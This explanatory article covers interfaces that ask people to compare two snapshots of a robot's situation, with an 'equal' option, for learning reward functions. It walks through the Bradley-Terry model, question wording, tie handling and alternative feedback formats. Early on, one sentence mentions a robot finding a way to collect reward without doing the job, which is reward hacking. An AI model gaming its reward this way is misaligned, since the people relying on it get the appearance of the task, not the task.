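# Asking People to Compare Two States: Query Interfaces with an "Equal" Option for Teaching AI

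## What a state comparison query is

A state comparison query shows a person two snapshots of a situation and asks which one is better. Some interfaces also include a button for "these are equal". Researchers use these queries in reward learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what a person wants from their behaviour or answers. Most of the work comes from robotics, where the snapshots show a robot arm and the objects around it. After tens or hundreds of answers, the system can estimate what the person wants in situations the queries didn't cover.

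State comparison queries are used to estimate a reward function, which gives each situation a number for how good it is. Someone could in principle write this function by hand, but *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022), a thesis on teaching robots through comparisons, calls this extremely challenging for complex tasks. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells et al., 2023) describes the usual routine, in which an engineer writes a reward function, trains the robot, watches what it does, and then revises the function, sometimes because the robot has found a way to collect reward without doing the job.

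### A mug, a plate and a laptop

Take a robot that tidies a table. On the table are a mug of coffee, a plate and a laptop. The owner wants the plate in a rack and the mug on a tray, and does not want coffee in the laptop. To write this down as a reward function, the owner would need exchange rates. How many centimetres between mug and laptop are worth one plate in the rack? Does the rate change when the mug is empty? Hardly anyone has these numbers in their head. But the owner can look at two snapshots:

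- **Snapshot A.** The plate is still in the middle of the table. The full mug is not on its tray, but it stands well away from the laptop.
- **Snapshot B.** The plate is in the rack. The full mug stands right beside the keyboard.

If the owner picks A, every exchange rate at which a racked plate outweighs the risk of a spill becomes much less plausible, though the actual rate is still unknown.

Each snapshot is a *state*, the situation at one moment. The *annotator* (the person who answers, here the owner) sees a picture, while the learning system works with a list of numbers. In the tabletop robot-arm simulations in *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025), the list has 23 entries. Three give the position of the robot's hand, nine give its orientation, nine locate a person, a stove and a laptop, and the last two describe the context, for example how hot the stove is and how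 full the cup is. The last two can cause trouble for an interface because the learner receives the exact fullness of the cup, while the annotator can judge it only if the picture shows it.

A *trajectory* is a sequence of states over time, which annotators usually see as a video clip. Much of the research on comparisons uses trajectories, and the mathematics carries over well to single states. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) puts both kinds of comparison into one family, in which comparing two states gives information about the difference between their rewards, and comparing two trajectories gives information about the difference between two sums of rewards. It is less certain that findings about how people answer carry over, because following and remembering two clips is a different task from looking at two still images.

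### The loop

A system that learns from these queries repeats five steps.

1. It picks two states from a pool of possible ones, say A and B.
2. It renders them, that is, turns each list of numbers into a picture.
3. It collects the annotator's answer.
4. It updates its estimate of the reward function.
5. It uses the new estimate to pick the next pair.

If the owner prefers A, a sensible next pair might leave the plate where it is and place the mug only a little closer to the laptop, to find out at what distance the owner starts to worry. It might instead show the mug empty.

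The rendering step usually relies on a simulator. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a study that ran the loop live with people comparing trajectories, gives two reasons. Letting a real robot carry out arbitrary motions is unsafe. A safety filter would solve that, but people would then see only acceptable behaviour, and reward models fitted to such answers overrate behaviour that people reject. The safety reason is weaker for snapshots, which do not require the robot to move, but the second reason still applies, so the pool has to contain some bad tables. If no snapshot shows the full mug beside the laptop, no answer can teach the system that the mug should not be there.

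Systems differ in how tightly they close the loop. In *Asking Smarter Questions* the estimate changed after every answer, so each participant got a different series of queries. Torne and colleagues worked in batches: after every 50 attempts by the robot, their system requested 20 answers, and if nobody responded within 30 seconds it went on training without them. The 12 participants in the user study by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues got no adaptive queries at all. Everyone answered the same 100 randomly drawn pairs for each of two features, and the models trained while the participant took a short break. (Strictly, then, this was a questionnaire with learning at the end.)

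The reason to adapt is that a single comparison carries very little information. Bıyık contrasts it with a demonstration, in which the learner observes what the person does at every step. An answer with two possible values gives at most one bit, and less when the learner could have guessed it, so choosing pairs well reduces the number of answers the learner needs. It can also make choosing easier for people. In a user study with tabletop and navigation tasks, participants rated how easy it was to choose between the trajectories in each pair on a seven-point scale. Pairs chosen by the method in *CRED* (2026) scored 6.0, against 4.5 and 5.0 for pairs from two other methods.

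State comparisons are quick. Torne and colleagues' volunteers each gave 30 answers in less than two minutes on average, or under four seconds a pair. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues told their participants to expect 100 pairs to take 8 to 10 minutes, or five to six seconds each. Those participants could also change the viewing angle.

### A formula for the answers

To update its estimate, the learner needs some assumption about how rewards lead to answers. The simplest query is a *forced choice*, which offers only the two states. Most systems assume that people usually pick the state with the higher reward, and do so more reliably when the difference in reward is large. If a system assumed that people always did so, a single mistaken answer would rule out the true reward function.

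The standard way to write this is the Bradley-Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It makes the chance of choosing a state proportional to the exponential of its reward. For two states this comes to

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

where R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two snapshots. Say A has a reward advantage of 1. Then R(B) − R(A) is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 gives about 73%. With no advantage the chance is 50%, with an advantage of 2 it is about 88%, and with 3 about 95%. Only the difference matters. Adding 10 to the reward of every possible table changes none of these figures, so the answers can never reveal how good a table is in absolute terms.

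The learner uses the same formula to infer the owner's preferences from their answers. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under one, spills matter most and A scores 1 higher than B; under the other, racked plates matter most and B scores 1 higher than A. The owner chooses A. That answer had a 73% chance under the spill hypothesis and a 27% chance under the plate hypothesis, so the learner now considers the spill hypothesis 73% likely. A similar answer to a similar pair raises this to 88%. Real learners update in the same way over far more than two hypotheses, though an "equal" button requires a longer formula.

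The 73% depends on the unit used to measure reward. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues multiplied the reward by 20 before applying the formula to simulate annotators, so their simulated annotators reached 73% at an advantage of only 0.05 and almost never erred at an advantage of 1. The learner did not know this multiplier and assumed it was 1. That is reasonable, since nobody can measure a real person's multiplier directly either, but it means that an advantage of 1 in a learned reward function has no meaning outside that function. Experiments with simulated annotators can also assume people far more consistent than those who will use the interface.

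A more worrying assumption is that the answer reflects the reward at all. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes the judgement a person would reach after considering everything relevant from the answer they actually give, which depends on what they happened to notice. An owner who overlooks that the mug is full will choose B because of the plate. If mugs are hard to see in the rendering, the owner will make the same mistake on the next pair, and so will other annotators. Collecting more answers averages out the random errors that Bradley-Terry allows for, but it doesn't correct a mistake that annotators share.

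### "Which do you prefer?" and "Which is closer to the goal?"

A query can show the same pair of pictures and the same buttons but ask either which state the annotator *prefers* or which state is *closer to a goal*. These questions can have different answers for snapshots A and B. The goal is the plate in the rack and the mug on the tray, and B meets half of it while A meets none. An annotator who reads the question literally can correctly say that B is closer to the goal and that A is preferable.

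Torne and colleagues put the goal question to 109 volunteers in 13 countries and collected 2,678 answers. The volunteers compared pairs of states from a simulated kitchen, where a robot had to open a slider, a microwave and a cabinet. The system fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the answers and used it to choose which earlier states the robot should return to and explore from; the model did not serve as a reward. The robot learned how to reach places from its own recorded attempts, so wrong answers slowed its exploration but did not teach it a wrong goal. It did better with the volunteers' answers than with answers from a simple hand-written rule.

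Their instructions mixed the two questions, though. Volunteers were told to say which image was closer to achieving the task, and then to click left or right depending on which image was "better". This probably did little harm in that kitchen, because opening the microwave doesn't endanger anything. But on a table with a full mug and a laptop, some annotators would answer one question and some the other, and the learner would treat the disagreement as noise.

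The choice of question also determines whether the learner can get comparisons without asking anyone. During a competent demonstration the robot mostly gets closer to the goal, so Torne and colleagues could count every later state as closer than every earlier one. A demonstration of 20 steps gives 210 such comparisons. Preference comparisons can't be generated this way, because a demonstrator may well carry the mug over the laptop on its way to the tray.

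Progress is hard to label when the robot fails. If it knocks the plate to the floor, for example, it is unclear how much of the task is done. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues) points out that the absolute progress labels used to train some reward models make sense for expert demonstrations but become ambiguous or ill-defined for failed attempts. It therefore adds comparisons between whole trajectories. A person who can't say whether a broken plate counts as 10% or 40% done can still say that an intact one is better.

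A builder who wants a reward function, which a robot will later try to maximise, should ask people which state they prefer. Asking which state is closer to the goal suits tasks that have a clear end state and few ways to do damage along the way, provided the learner uses the answers only as hints about where to explore next.

A query can also ask about just one feature. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues asked their 12 participants in which state the robot better respected a named feature, such as its distance to the stove. Two states with the stove off could count as equal, however near the robot's hand was. They also trained reward functions on answers to "which do you prefer?", but only simulated users gave those answers.

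### The screen

The interface to design shows the owner two views of the table, one for A and one for B, beside a single question. Camera controls let the owner turn the scene and look behind the laptop. Below are three buttons, for A, B and "states are equal". The designer can make the objects that matter stand out by colour, so that a full mug looks different from an empty one at first glance.

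The closest precedent is a study by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, which used a screen with all of these parts. Participants rated how well the resulting models captured their wishes, on a scale from 4 to 28. The average rating rose from 12.3 with no answers to 19.4 after 25 answers and 22.7 after 100, so people can evidently teach a model something through such a screen. Every participant had the camera, the colours and the third button, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

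Each part requires a decision, and the two studies that put state pairs before real people decided differently almost everywhere.

| Part | Decision | Forsey-Smerek and colleagues | Torne and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Preference, progress or one feature? | Which state better respects a named feature | Which image is closer to achieving the task |
| Views | Both at once, or one at a time? | One at a time, with a switch between them | Left and right |
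| Camera | Can the annotator move it? | Yes | Still images |
| Buttons | Which answers besides A and B? | "States are equal" | "I don't know", which skips the pair |
| Colour | What should stand out? | Objects that matter to the context, such as utensils | The two states in blue and red, the goal in green |

The largest difference between the buttons, which their layout does not show, is that "States are equal" gives the learner evidence and "I don't know" does not. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), the learner did better in three of four simulated tasks when it used "About Equal" answers than when it discarded them. But this evidence can be misleading, because an owner who cannot see the mug behind the laptop's screen may press "equal" when the two tables only look the same. The learner will then infer that the mug's position does not matter.

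## When to ask for state comparisons, and when to ask something else

State comparisons suit preferences that a still picture can show and that come in degrees, such as how far a full mug should stand from a laptop. If the owner cares about how the robot moves, comparing two video clips works better. If the preference is a simple yes or no, labeling a single state is quicker. An owner who already knows exactly what the table should look like can arrange the objects, or tell the robot what to change, instead of waiting for the right question.

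The timings below come from different people doing different tasks, so a difference of a second or two between formats means little.

### What a snapshot leaves out

Suppose the owner sees a snapshot with the plate in the rack and the full mug on its tray. The robot may have carried both there carefully. It may have swung the mug over the laptop at full speed and happened not to spill it. Or it may have dropped the plate, picked it up and put it in the rack with the chipped edge facing away from the camera. All three produce the same snapshot, so the owner will give the same answer.

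Snapshots can still teach the robot something about the route. If the owner objects to the mug being above the laptop, the system can add the state "full mug in mid-air above the keyboard" to the pool. The owner will rate it worse than a mug in mid-air above bare table, and the learned reward function will then give a low number to every moment the robot spends there. This works for any objection to a place or an arrangement, provided the pool contains states from the middle of a movement as well as finished tables.

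State comparisons don't work for teaching speed. One picture doesn't show how fast the mug is moving, and the learner often has no speed data either. For example, the 23 numbers in the simulations by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues include no velocity. A reward function learned from snapshots can even favour rushing the mug over the laptop, which the owner would hate. A movement's reward is a sum over its time steps, so a robot that takes five steps to carry the mug over the laptop receives the low reward five times, while one that does it in a single step receives it once.

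Bobu, Paxton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, mention a possible way round this, which they leave to future work. A learner that receives the positions of objects in two frames could learn what speed is acceptable. Similarly, an interface could show the annotator two frames a fraction of a second apart, or an arrow for the velocity. The annotator and the learner both need this information, because an arrow on the screen doesn't help if the learner's input doesn't capture speed.

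A picture of a state shows only some kinds of damage. Spilled coffee stays on the table and is visible if the simulator renders it. A hairline crack isn't visible, and neither is anything that is over by the time of the snapshot, such as the robot's elbow brushing past someone's face.

Clips show most of this, but they take longer. Two five-second clips played one after the other take ten seconds to watch before the annotator starts to decide, while people in the studies above answered a state comparison in roughly four to six seconds. The answer is also harder to interpret. In the simulations in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), each movement lasted 500 time steps, and any of them could have decided the choice. The person may have liked the wide berth around an obstacle, or the gentle finish.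 Two snapshots that differ only in the position of the mug leave much less to guess.

A builder could use both formats, starting with snapshots to settle where things should go, then using a smaller number of clips to settle how the robot gets them there.

### Comparisons that only steer exploration

The kitchen study by Torne and colleagues is the best evidence that untrained people can give useful state comparisons quickly. The two states were coloured blue and red, with buttons to match, and the "I don't know" button was grey. Volunteers could answer on a phone, after getting written instructions, a video of a successful run and a couple of worked examples.

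The 109 volunteers were unpaid acquaintances of the researchers and their collaborators. They could stop before reaching the suggested 30 answers, and they gave 2,678 in total, about 25 each.

What the robot did with the answers matters more for a builder than the speed. The method is called Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), and it repeats four steps:

1. The robot keeps an archive of the states it has reached so far.
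2. A model trained on the volunteers' answers gives each of these states a closeness score. A higher score means closer to the goal.
3. The robot picks a state from the archive, usually one with a high score, goes back there and tries random movements.
4. It adds whatever it reaches to the archive and learns from the recording.

In step 3, the chance of picking a state s is proportional to exp(α · c(s)), where c(s) is its closeness score and α sets how far the robot trusts the scores. With α at 1, the robot returns to a state about 7.4 times as often as to one that scores 2 points lower. With α at 0, it ignores the answers and picks any archived state with equal probability. (Anyone who implements this from the paper should watch the sign. The formula for fitting the model gives closer states a higher score, but the formula for picking states treats the score as a distance. Copied as they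 stand, the two would send the robot back to the states furthest from the goal.)

Step 4 makes the method tolerant of mistakes. Suppose the robot tries to open the microwave but ends up with the slider half open. The recording is still a good example of how to get a slider half open, so the system relabels it as if that had been the goal and trains the robot to imitate it. Researchers call this hindsight relabelling, and it uses no human answers.

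Suppose several volunteers click the wrong button, and a state with everything closed gets a high score. The robot keeps returning to that state and wastes attempts, but each recording still correctly shows how to get from one state to another. If the scores had been used as the reward, the robot would have learned to stay in that state.

Torne and colleagues tested this with simulated answers in a small navigation task, where a robot crosses four rooms to reach a goal about 1.6 units from its start. When they added noise of size 1 to the distances used to generate the answers, the learned scores had three peaks, only one of them at the goal. The robot still reached the goal, but took longer because it explored around all three peaks. A method that climbs towards the highest score could have got stuck on either of the wrong ones. In a block-stacking task, also with simulated answers, HuGE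 finished the stack, while a robot trained on a reward function learned from comparisons ended 6.5 units short on average, hardly better than the 6.7 of a robot rewarded only for finishing.

Another test in the four rooms was closer to how real people answer. The simulated annotator answered only when the two states' distances from the goal differed by at least a set amount. Even when that amount was about the distance between the centres of neighbouring rooms, the robot learned the way, though clearly more slowly. A learner can apparently cope with annotators who can tell states apart only when the difference is large.

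However, HuGE doesn't learn what anyone prefers. It needs the goal in advance (the picture shown in green), so it can't learn whether the owner wants the mug on the tray. The imitation step also accepts any recorded route that led to the goal, including one that passes over the laptop. The noise in the tests was random, but if most volunteers misread the same picture in the same way, the robot would spend most of its time in the wrong place, and only the randomness in step 3 could get it out.

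Torne and colleagues ran the kitchen experiment again with 4 annotators instead of 109. The 4 gave 1,670 answers, or more than 400 each. The robot did better with the crowd of 109, and the researchers suggest that a wider variety of feedback does no harm. That seems fair, but the crowd also gave 60% more answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether 109 people are better than 4 who give the same total number of answers.

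The method also worked on a real robot arm with few answers. One annotator gave about 130 answers over 20 or 30 hours (the paper gives both figures) while the arm learned to pick up and place objects, and 150 over six hours while it learned to draw the letter U. Both times the arm started with five imperfect demonstrations. Demonstrations and comparisons work well together. In the block-stacking simulation, a robot that only imitated five demonstrations ended 1.91 units from the finished stack, while one that also used comparisons ended 0.01 units away.

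Two results from the four-room simulations may help in planning an annotator's time. Five answers per batch worked about as well as 20 or 100, but a single answer worked much worse. Asking for batches more often got the robot to its goal in fewer attempts but took more answers in total. Torne and colleagues therefore suggest asking often when training a real robot, and less often in simulation, where attempts are easier to run.

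### Labelling or arranging a single state

Instead of comparing two tables, the owner could look at one and say whether the mug is near the laptop. This kind of question is very quick to answer. Bobu and colleagues report that an expert user labelled 100 states in 2 minutes, or 1.2 seconds each.

The same user needed 10 minutes for 100 *demonstrations*, which in the study by Bobu and colleagues means arranging objects in a simulator and labelling the result. In most of robotics, a demonstration means that a person steers the robot through the task, for example with a joystick or a virtual reality headset. This gives the learner a whole sequence of good actions, but it is tiring for the person. Six seconds each is plausible for dragging a mug next to a can and clicking "near", but it isn't an estimate of how long it takes to drive a robot arm. Both figures come from a footnote about one experienced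 user, so a first-time annotator will probably be slower.

Their method, Perceptual Concept Bootstrapping, teaches a robot to recognise concepts such as "near", "above" or "upright" through its own camera. Learning these directly from camera data takes far too many labels, so the person's labels first train a small model that works from the exact positions and sizes of objects, which a simulator provides. The small model then labels 80,000 simulated scenes, and those scenes train a larger model that works from camera data. For most of the nine concepts, the larger model classified at least 80% of test scenes correctly after 500 labels, or about 10 minutes of work at the expert's pace. A model trained directly on the person's labels did no better than chance on six of the nine. The same approach should work for state comparisons, since the learner there usually has access to the exact positions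 too.

Simulated annotators gave all the answers in these learning experiments. The only human contribution to the figures is the timing.

Labels teach the learner little when positive examples are rare, and comparisons share this weakness to a smaller extent. For most of the concepts, placing two objects at random produces only about 8 positive examples for every 100 negative ones, so an annotator asked about "above" would mostly answer no. A person who arranges the objects can produce as many positive examples as they like, and for most concepts the arranged scenes taught the model far more than randomly chosen ones. Bobu and colleagues made up much of the difference by labeling a mix of random scenes, scenes where the current model was unsure, and slightly altered copies of examples that had already received a rare answer.

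With arranged scenes and a few questions about features, learning levelled off after 200 to 300 scenes. Arranging that many takes 20 to 30 minutes at the expert's pace, and the same person could give 1,000 to 1,500 labels in that time. Arranging scenes is worth the effort mainly when the system can't find positive examples on its own.

A comparison can be informative even when both states are negative examples. If neither of two mugs is above the can, one may still be closer to being above it. Comparisons also don't require the annotator to choose a cutoff. To label mugs as "near" the laptop, the annotator has to choose a distance and apply it consistently across a few hundred tables. A simulated annotator does this perfectly, but a person who has just seen a mug touching the keyboard may well call the next one, ten centimetres away, "not near".

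The *feature questions* in the study cost almost nothing. Before the teaching started, the system asked three things:

- Does the concept concern a single object?
- Does it depend on the objects' absolute positions or on their positions relative to each other?
- Do the sizes of the objects matter?

Each answer lets the learner drop some of its inputs. For "upright", it can forget about the second object, and if size doesn't matter it can forget the bounding boxes. The three answers sped up learning for all nine concepts, whether the examples were random or arranged. Any interface for state comparisons could ask such questions before the first pair. (Asking after each answer which feature mattered is a different technique.)

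Bobu and colleagues also flipped 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the simulated labels. The method held up reasonably well to about 10%, but at 25% the learned concepts were much worse. It tolerates fewer errors than HuGE because a wrong answer directly affects the concept the robot learns, whereas in HuGE it only slows learning. The researchers doubt that random flips model human mistakes well. Real annotators are more likely to make mistakes on borderline cases or when the view is poor.

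### Choosing between two, or ranking several

If two snapshots are good, four might be better. Someone who ranks four tables from best to worst has implicitly answered six pairwise comparisons.

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested how this works out with real people. The study is older than its date suggests, since the researchers wrote it in 2022. Participants improved either a text summary or the colours of a photo by giving feedback on versions that a computer proposed, for up to 20 rounds per item. Nobody judged robots or three-dimensional scenes. The analysis covers 360 people, who each used one of six interfaces:

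- rating one version on a slider;
- choosing between two versions;
- rating several versions on sliders;
- ranking several versions without ties;
- ranking several versions with ties allowed;
- placing several versions on a labelled scale from terrible to excellent, which records both the order and the gaps between them.

Rating one version at a time performed worst. People went through more rounds and spent more time per version than when they compared pairs. Ratings can also drift, because a version that seemed like a 70 in the first round may look like a 50 after better versions have appeared.

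Choosing between two versions took less time per round than ranking or rating several, but Ou and colleagues found no clear difference between pairs and rankings in time per version. A list gives more comparisons, but it takes longer because there is more to look at.

The researchers recommend the scale that records gaps, except when quick decisions are the priority, where they recommend pairs. Their results support the scale for photos but not clearly for text. In the photo task, the computer's estimate of how much people liked the results was significantly higher with the scale than with pairs or either kind of ranking. In the text task, the published coefficients show no significant difference between the scale and the two rankings, and the difference between the scale and pairs favors pairs. Participants in the photo task felt they gave clearer feedback with the scale than with pairs,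 by about 14 points out of 100. Satisfaction with the results did not differ significantly between the scale and pairs in either task.

In this study, the system discarded ties and "I don't know" answers when people compared pairs or ranked versions, because the learning software had no way to use a tie. The study therefore can't show how much a learner would gain from the ties an "equal" button collects. It does show that people want some way to express a tie, since those who had to rank without ties answered "I don't know" more often than those who could rank two versions as equal.

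Pairs look like the safer choice for snapshots of a table. People can easily take in even five versions of a photo at a glance, but the owner may want to turn each three-dimensional scene around to see behind the laptop, and comparing four would take a lot of turning. Ou and colleagues expect that people may behave differently with 3D content for much the same reason, and leave this for future work. If the number of rounds limits the project, for example because the robot needs an hour of training between them, a short ranking would be worth trying.

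### Letting the owner build the pair

In all the formats so far except arranging, the system selects what to show. This wastes the owner's knowledge of the answer, which the system lacks.

Suppose the owner starts to worry when a full mug is less than 30 centimetres from the laptop. A system that knows only that this distance is between 0 and 64 centimetres, and halves the range with each question, needs six questions to find it to the nearest centimetre. The owner could instead show two examples, a mug at 29 centimetres, which is too close, and another at 31, which is fine. Two examples are enough because a teacher who knows the threshold can choose examples that convey more than one bit each, while the learner's own questions yield at most one bit each on average.

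In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) applied this idea to pairs of table arrangements. The person drags a fork, a knife and a cup into place around a plate in two scenes, one better and one worse, and the robot learns from the pair. To choose a good pair, the teacher needs to know what the robot has already learned. That gets difficult when several members of a household take turns teaching it, so someone may teach it something it has already learned.

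In simulations, a teacher who always knew exactly what the learner believed needed about half as many rounds as a learner that chose its own questions. To reach the same agreement with the true preferences, the teacher needed about 0.8 rounds for every number the learner had to estimate, while the learner needed about 1.6. Four teachers who took turns without seeing each other's pairs needed about 1.1 rounds per number, still fewer than the learner needed alone.

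The remedy for forgetful households is an *understanding statement*. The robot shows the teacher a pair of arrangements to express something it has already learned, such as that the cup belongs to the right of the plate, so the teacher can move on to something else. When the robot chose statements to correct what the teacher was most wrong about, the four simulated teachers needed about 0.95 rounds per number.

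Mirenzi and Admoni then ran a study with 101 people, each of whom alternated with a simulated second teacher whose pairs they couldn't see. The robot ended up closer to the true preferences with the well-chosen statements than with no statements or with ones that only summarised its average belief. The effects were small, at 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations of the within-person differences.

People built the pairs in all three conditions that the researchers analysed. They left out two other conditions, in which the robot chose the pairs, so the study doesn't show that people's own pairs beat the system's. The claim that teachers need half the rounds therefore rests on simulated teachers, who never make a mistake and could use any comparison the mathematics allows, even one that no real arrangement of cutlery would produce. The human participants also had help, because each task came with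 a picture of the correct table. An owner with only a vague sense of what looks right would find it harder to build a good pair.

Fewer rounds don't necessarily take less time. If arranging one scene takes about six seconds, as it did for Bobu and colleagues' expert, then building a pair takes about twelve, or two to three times as long as answering a comparison. Halving the number of rounds would then save no time. Letting the owner build pairs makes more sense as an occasional extra. The owner may know about a danger that would never turn up in the system's pool, such as the cat's habit of pushing mugs off the left side of the table, and a "show me" button would let them add it.

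### Saying what to change

When people compare two clips, they often have a reason in mind, such as the arm passing too close to the stove, but the system doesn't receive that reason. Hirota and colleagues therefore show the person a single clip and ask for a short comment on what should be different, like "move farther from the stove".

To use such a comment, the system has to relate it to movement, so before teaching starts it trains on pairs of movements with sentences that describe how they differ. "Move faster" fits a pair if the robot is faster in the second movement, whichever one people prefer. The system learns to place movements and sentences in the same mathematical space, where a sentence corresponds to a direction and "faster" leads from slow movements towards fast ones.

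When the owner comments on a clip, the system takes a step from that movement in the direction of the comment and treats the resulting imaginary movement as better than the one in the clip. It feeds the result into the Bradley-Terry formula as an ordinary comparison. The owner could have asked for any change and chose to mention the stove, so keeping away from the stove probably matters more to them than other changes. The system adds further comparisons to reflect this.

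Hirota and colleagues tried the method with a real robot that had to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Commenting scored on average 23.9% better in people's ratings than choosing between two movements, and was 11.3% more time-efficient. Each of their user studies had only 10 participants. Their simulations chose the pairs for the comparison method at random, so a comparison interface that chooses its pairs well might close some of the gap.

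Preparation is the bigger obstacle. For this one kitchen set-up, the researchers collected 321 movements and 496 sentences, many of them written by a language model. Even so, in two simulated environments the system matched sentences to movements correctly only 83% to 85% of the time. The system also may not understand a comment about something outside its training examples, such as the noise the robot makes.

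Comments and comparisons also tell the learner different things. "Keep the mug farther from the laptop" gives a direction but no distance, and it doesn't settle how much distance to give up to get a plate into the rack. A person comparing snapshots A and B in the mug and laptop example has to make that tradeoff. The method that learns from comments works on whole movements, so using it for still scenes would first require training it on pairs of table scenes. But comments are useful when the issue is speed or route, which a snapshot can't show.

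### Which format to use

The times for labelling and arranging come from one expert. The time for building a pair is a guess, made by doubling the time for arranging one scene.

| Format | What the person does | Time per answer | What the learner gets | Good for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | Picks the better snapshot | About 4 to 6 seconds | Which of two rewards is higher | Arrangements, distances and trade-offs visible in a still picture |
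| Two clips | Watches both, picks the better one | At least the length of both clips, if they play in turn | Which of two sums of rewards is higher | Speed, route, damage along the way |
| Label on one state | Says yes or no | About 1 second | Which side of a line the state falls on | Concepts with a clear cut-off and plenty of positive examples |
| Arranging one state | Moves the objects and labels the result | About 6 seconds | An example of the person's choosing | Rare situations that the system doesn't find by itself |
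| Demonstration | Steers the robot through the task | At least the length of the task | A full sequence of actions | Giving the robot a start, before comparisons refine it |
| Ranking several | Puts them in order | Longer than a pair, similar per item | Several linked comparisons | Simple pictures, or when rounds are scarce |
| Building a pair | Arranges a better and a worse state | Perhaps 12 seconds | A comparison aimed at what the learner lacks | People who know exactly what they want |
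| Comment on one clip | Says what should change | One clip and a short sentence | A direction for improvement, and a hint of what matters most | Reasons and manner of movement, if training data exist |

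## Which answers to offer, and what "equal" means

Every state comparison query needs a button for each of the two states. It is harder to decide what to offer an owner who doesn't want to press either. People hesitate for at least four reasons:

- they see the difference and don't care about it;
- the difference is too small for them to see;
- each state is better in a different respect;
- they didn't understand the pictures, or didn't really look.

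A single "States are equal" button, like the one in the 2025 study by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, records all four the same way, but the learner should treat each one differently.

### Four reasons to press "equal"

Suppose one snapshot shows the plate in the left slot of the rack and the other shows it in the right slot. The owner sees the difference and doesn't mind either way. The learner should record a tie and give both slots about the same reward. This answer is useful because the learner might otherwise have asked several more questions to find out whether the slot matters.

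Now suppose the full mug is 30 centimetres from the laptop in one snapshot and 29 in the other. The owner cares a lot about this distance but can't see a one-centimetre difference in a picture, so he answers "equal". If the learner assumes that every centimetre is worth a fixed amount, and takes "equal" to mean a reward difference of exactly zero, it will conclude from this one answer that distance is worth nothing. It should instead take "equal" to mean a reward difference below some limit, the *perception threshold* (written δ). Then the answer only rules out a very high value per centimetre.

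Some differences are hard to see but still matter a lot. A mug hanging slightly over the edge of a table can look much like one standing just inside it. A perception threshold doesn't help here because it is based on the assumption that people miss only small differences in reward, so the builder has to improve the picture instead.

In the mug and laptop example, snapshot A keeps the coffee away from the laptop, and snapshot B has the plate in the rack. One owner may press "equal" because the two advantages roughly cancel out. That is among the most informative answers an owner can give, since it shows how much one advantage matters relative to the other, which nobody could write down at the start. Another owner may press "equal" because they have no idea how to weigh a plate against a laptop. If the learner recorded a tie, it would be recording a preference the owner doesn't have. It should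 set the pair aside and try an easier trade-off, for example with the mug a little further from the keyboard.

Finally, the laptop's screen may hide the mug in both pictures, or the owner may want to stop after answering 80 pairs. The learner should discard answers given for these reasons. If several people get stuck on the same pair, the builder should look at the pictures.

Treating a real tie as a skip loses one answer, but treating a skip as a tie teaches the learner something false. Simulations in which ties help the learner may overstate the benefit, because simulated annotators don't overlook objects such as mugs, as people can.

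### What earlier interfaces offered

*Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise* (Holladay, Javdani et al., 2016) builds on the idea that a learner can use people's ability to recognise a difficult comparison. If someone can't choose between left and right, the paper's learner, CLAUS, infers that the rewards of the two options differ by less than some threshold. This threshold varies from person to person. CLAUS allows for several values without estimating which one is right, because the aim is only to learn the rewards.

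On their poster, Holladay and colleagues list three hypotheses for a user study:

1. The label on the third button affects how people perform.
2. A learner that accounts for uncertainty needs fewer queries.
3. It is as accurate as a learner that forces people to choose.

The two labels were "About Equal" and "I am not sure". According to the abstract, CLAUS needed fewer queries than algorithms that forced a choice, with nearly the same accuracy, but the abstract gives no result for the labels. Holladay and colleagues' slides show "About Equal" as the third button in the comparison with forced choice.

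Participants in this study looked at two lines, not states or clips, and said which was longer. The researchers therefore knew the right answer, but the task covers only one of the four reasons for hesitating, a difference too small to see. Someone who isn't sure which line is longer also knows that the lines are about equal, so the two labels mean nearly the same thing. The labels mean different things for table scenes, because an owner who can't find the mug isn't sure which table is better but has no reason to think they are about equally good.

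Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave people separate options for the two cases. Their annotators watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from simulated robots and Atari games. Most were contractors who knew the task only from a one- or two-sentence description. They could prefer one clip, mark the two as equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The system stored "equally good" as half a vote for each clip, which pushes the learner towards giving both the same total reward. It excluded pairs that people couldn't compare from its data.

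This handles both the plate in the left or right slot and the hidden mug with one extra button. It doesn't seem to slow people down much, since the contractors averaged three to five seconds per query. Someone who can't decide between a racked plate and a safe laptop still has to work out which of the two buttons applies.

Snapshots may produce more ties than clips do. In some Atari games points are rare, so the simulated annotators in the same study, which always preferred the clip with more points, often had to declare a tie. Christiano and colleagues note that ties still give the learner a lot of information if they aren't too common, and that using clips kept them from making up a large majority. A single frame is less likely to contain anything that earns points. Anyone who builds an interface for snapshots should therefore pick pairs with a visible difference, or they will collect many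 equal answers. In the study's simulated robot tasks, the learner would also have needed many more comparisons with single frames to do as well as it did with clips.

A learner that picks its own pairs can choose ones that people struggle to tell apart. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained several reward models at once and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. These clips often looked identical to a person because they might differ only in a slight bend of the robot's joints. Hejna and Sadigh therefore added a "skip" option, asked users to choose it whenever they couldn't decide, and mixed in more randomly chosen pairs.

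Every skip counted towards the total number of queries, which seems right because a person who skips a pair has still spent time looking at it. Reporting only the answered pairs makes a system seem more efficient than it is.

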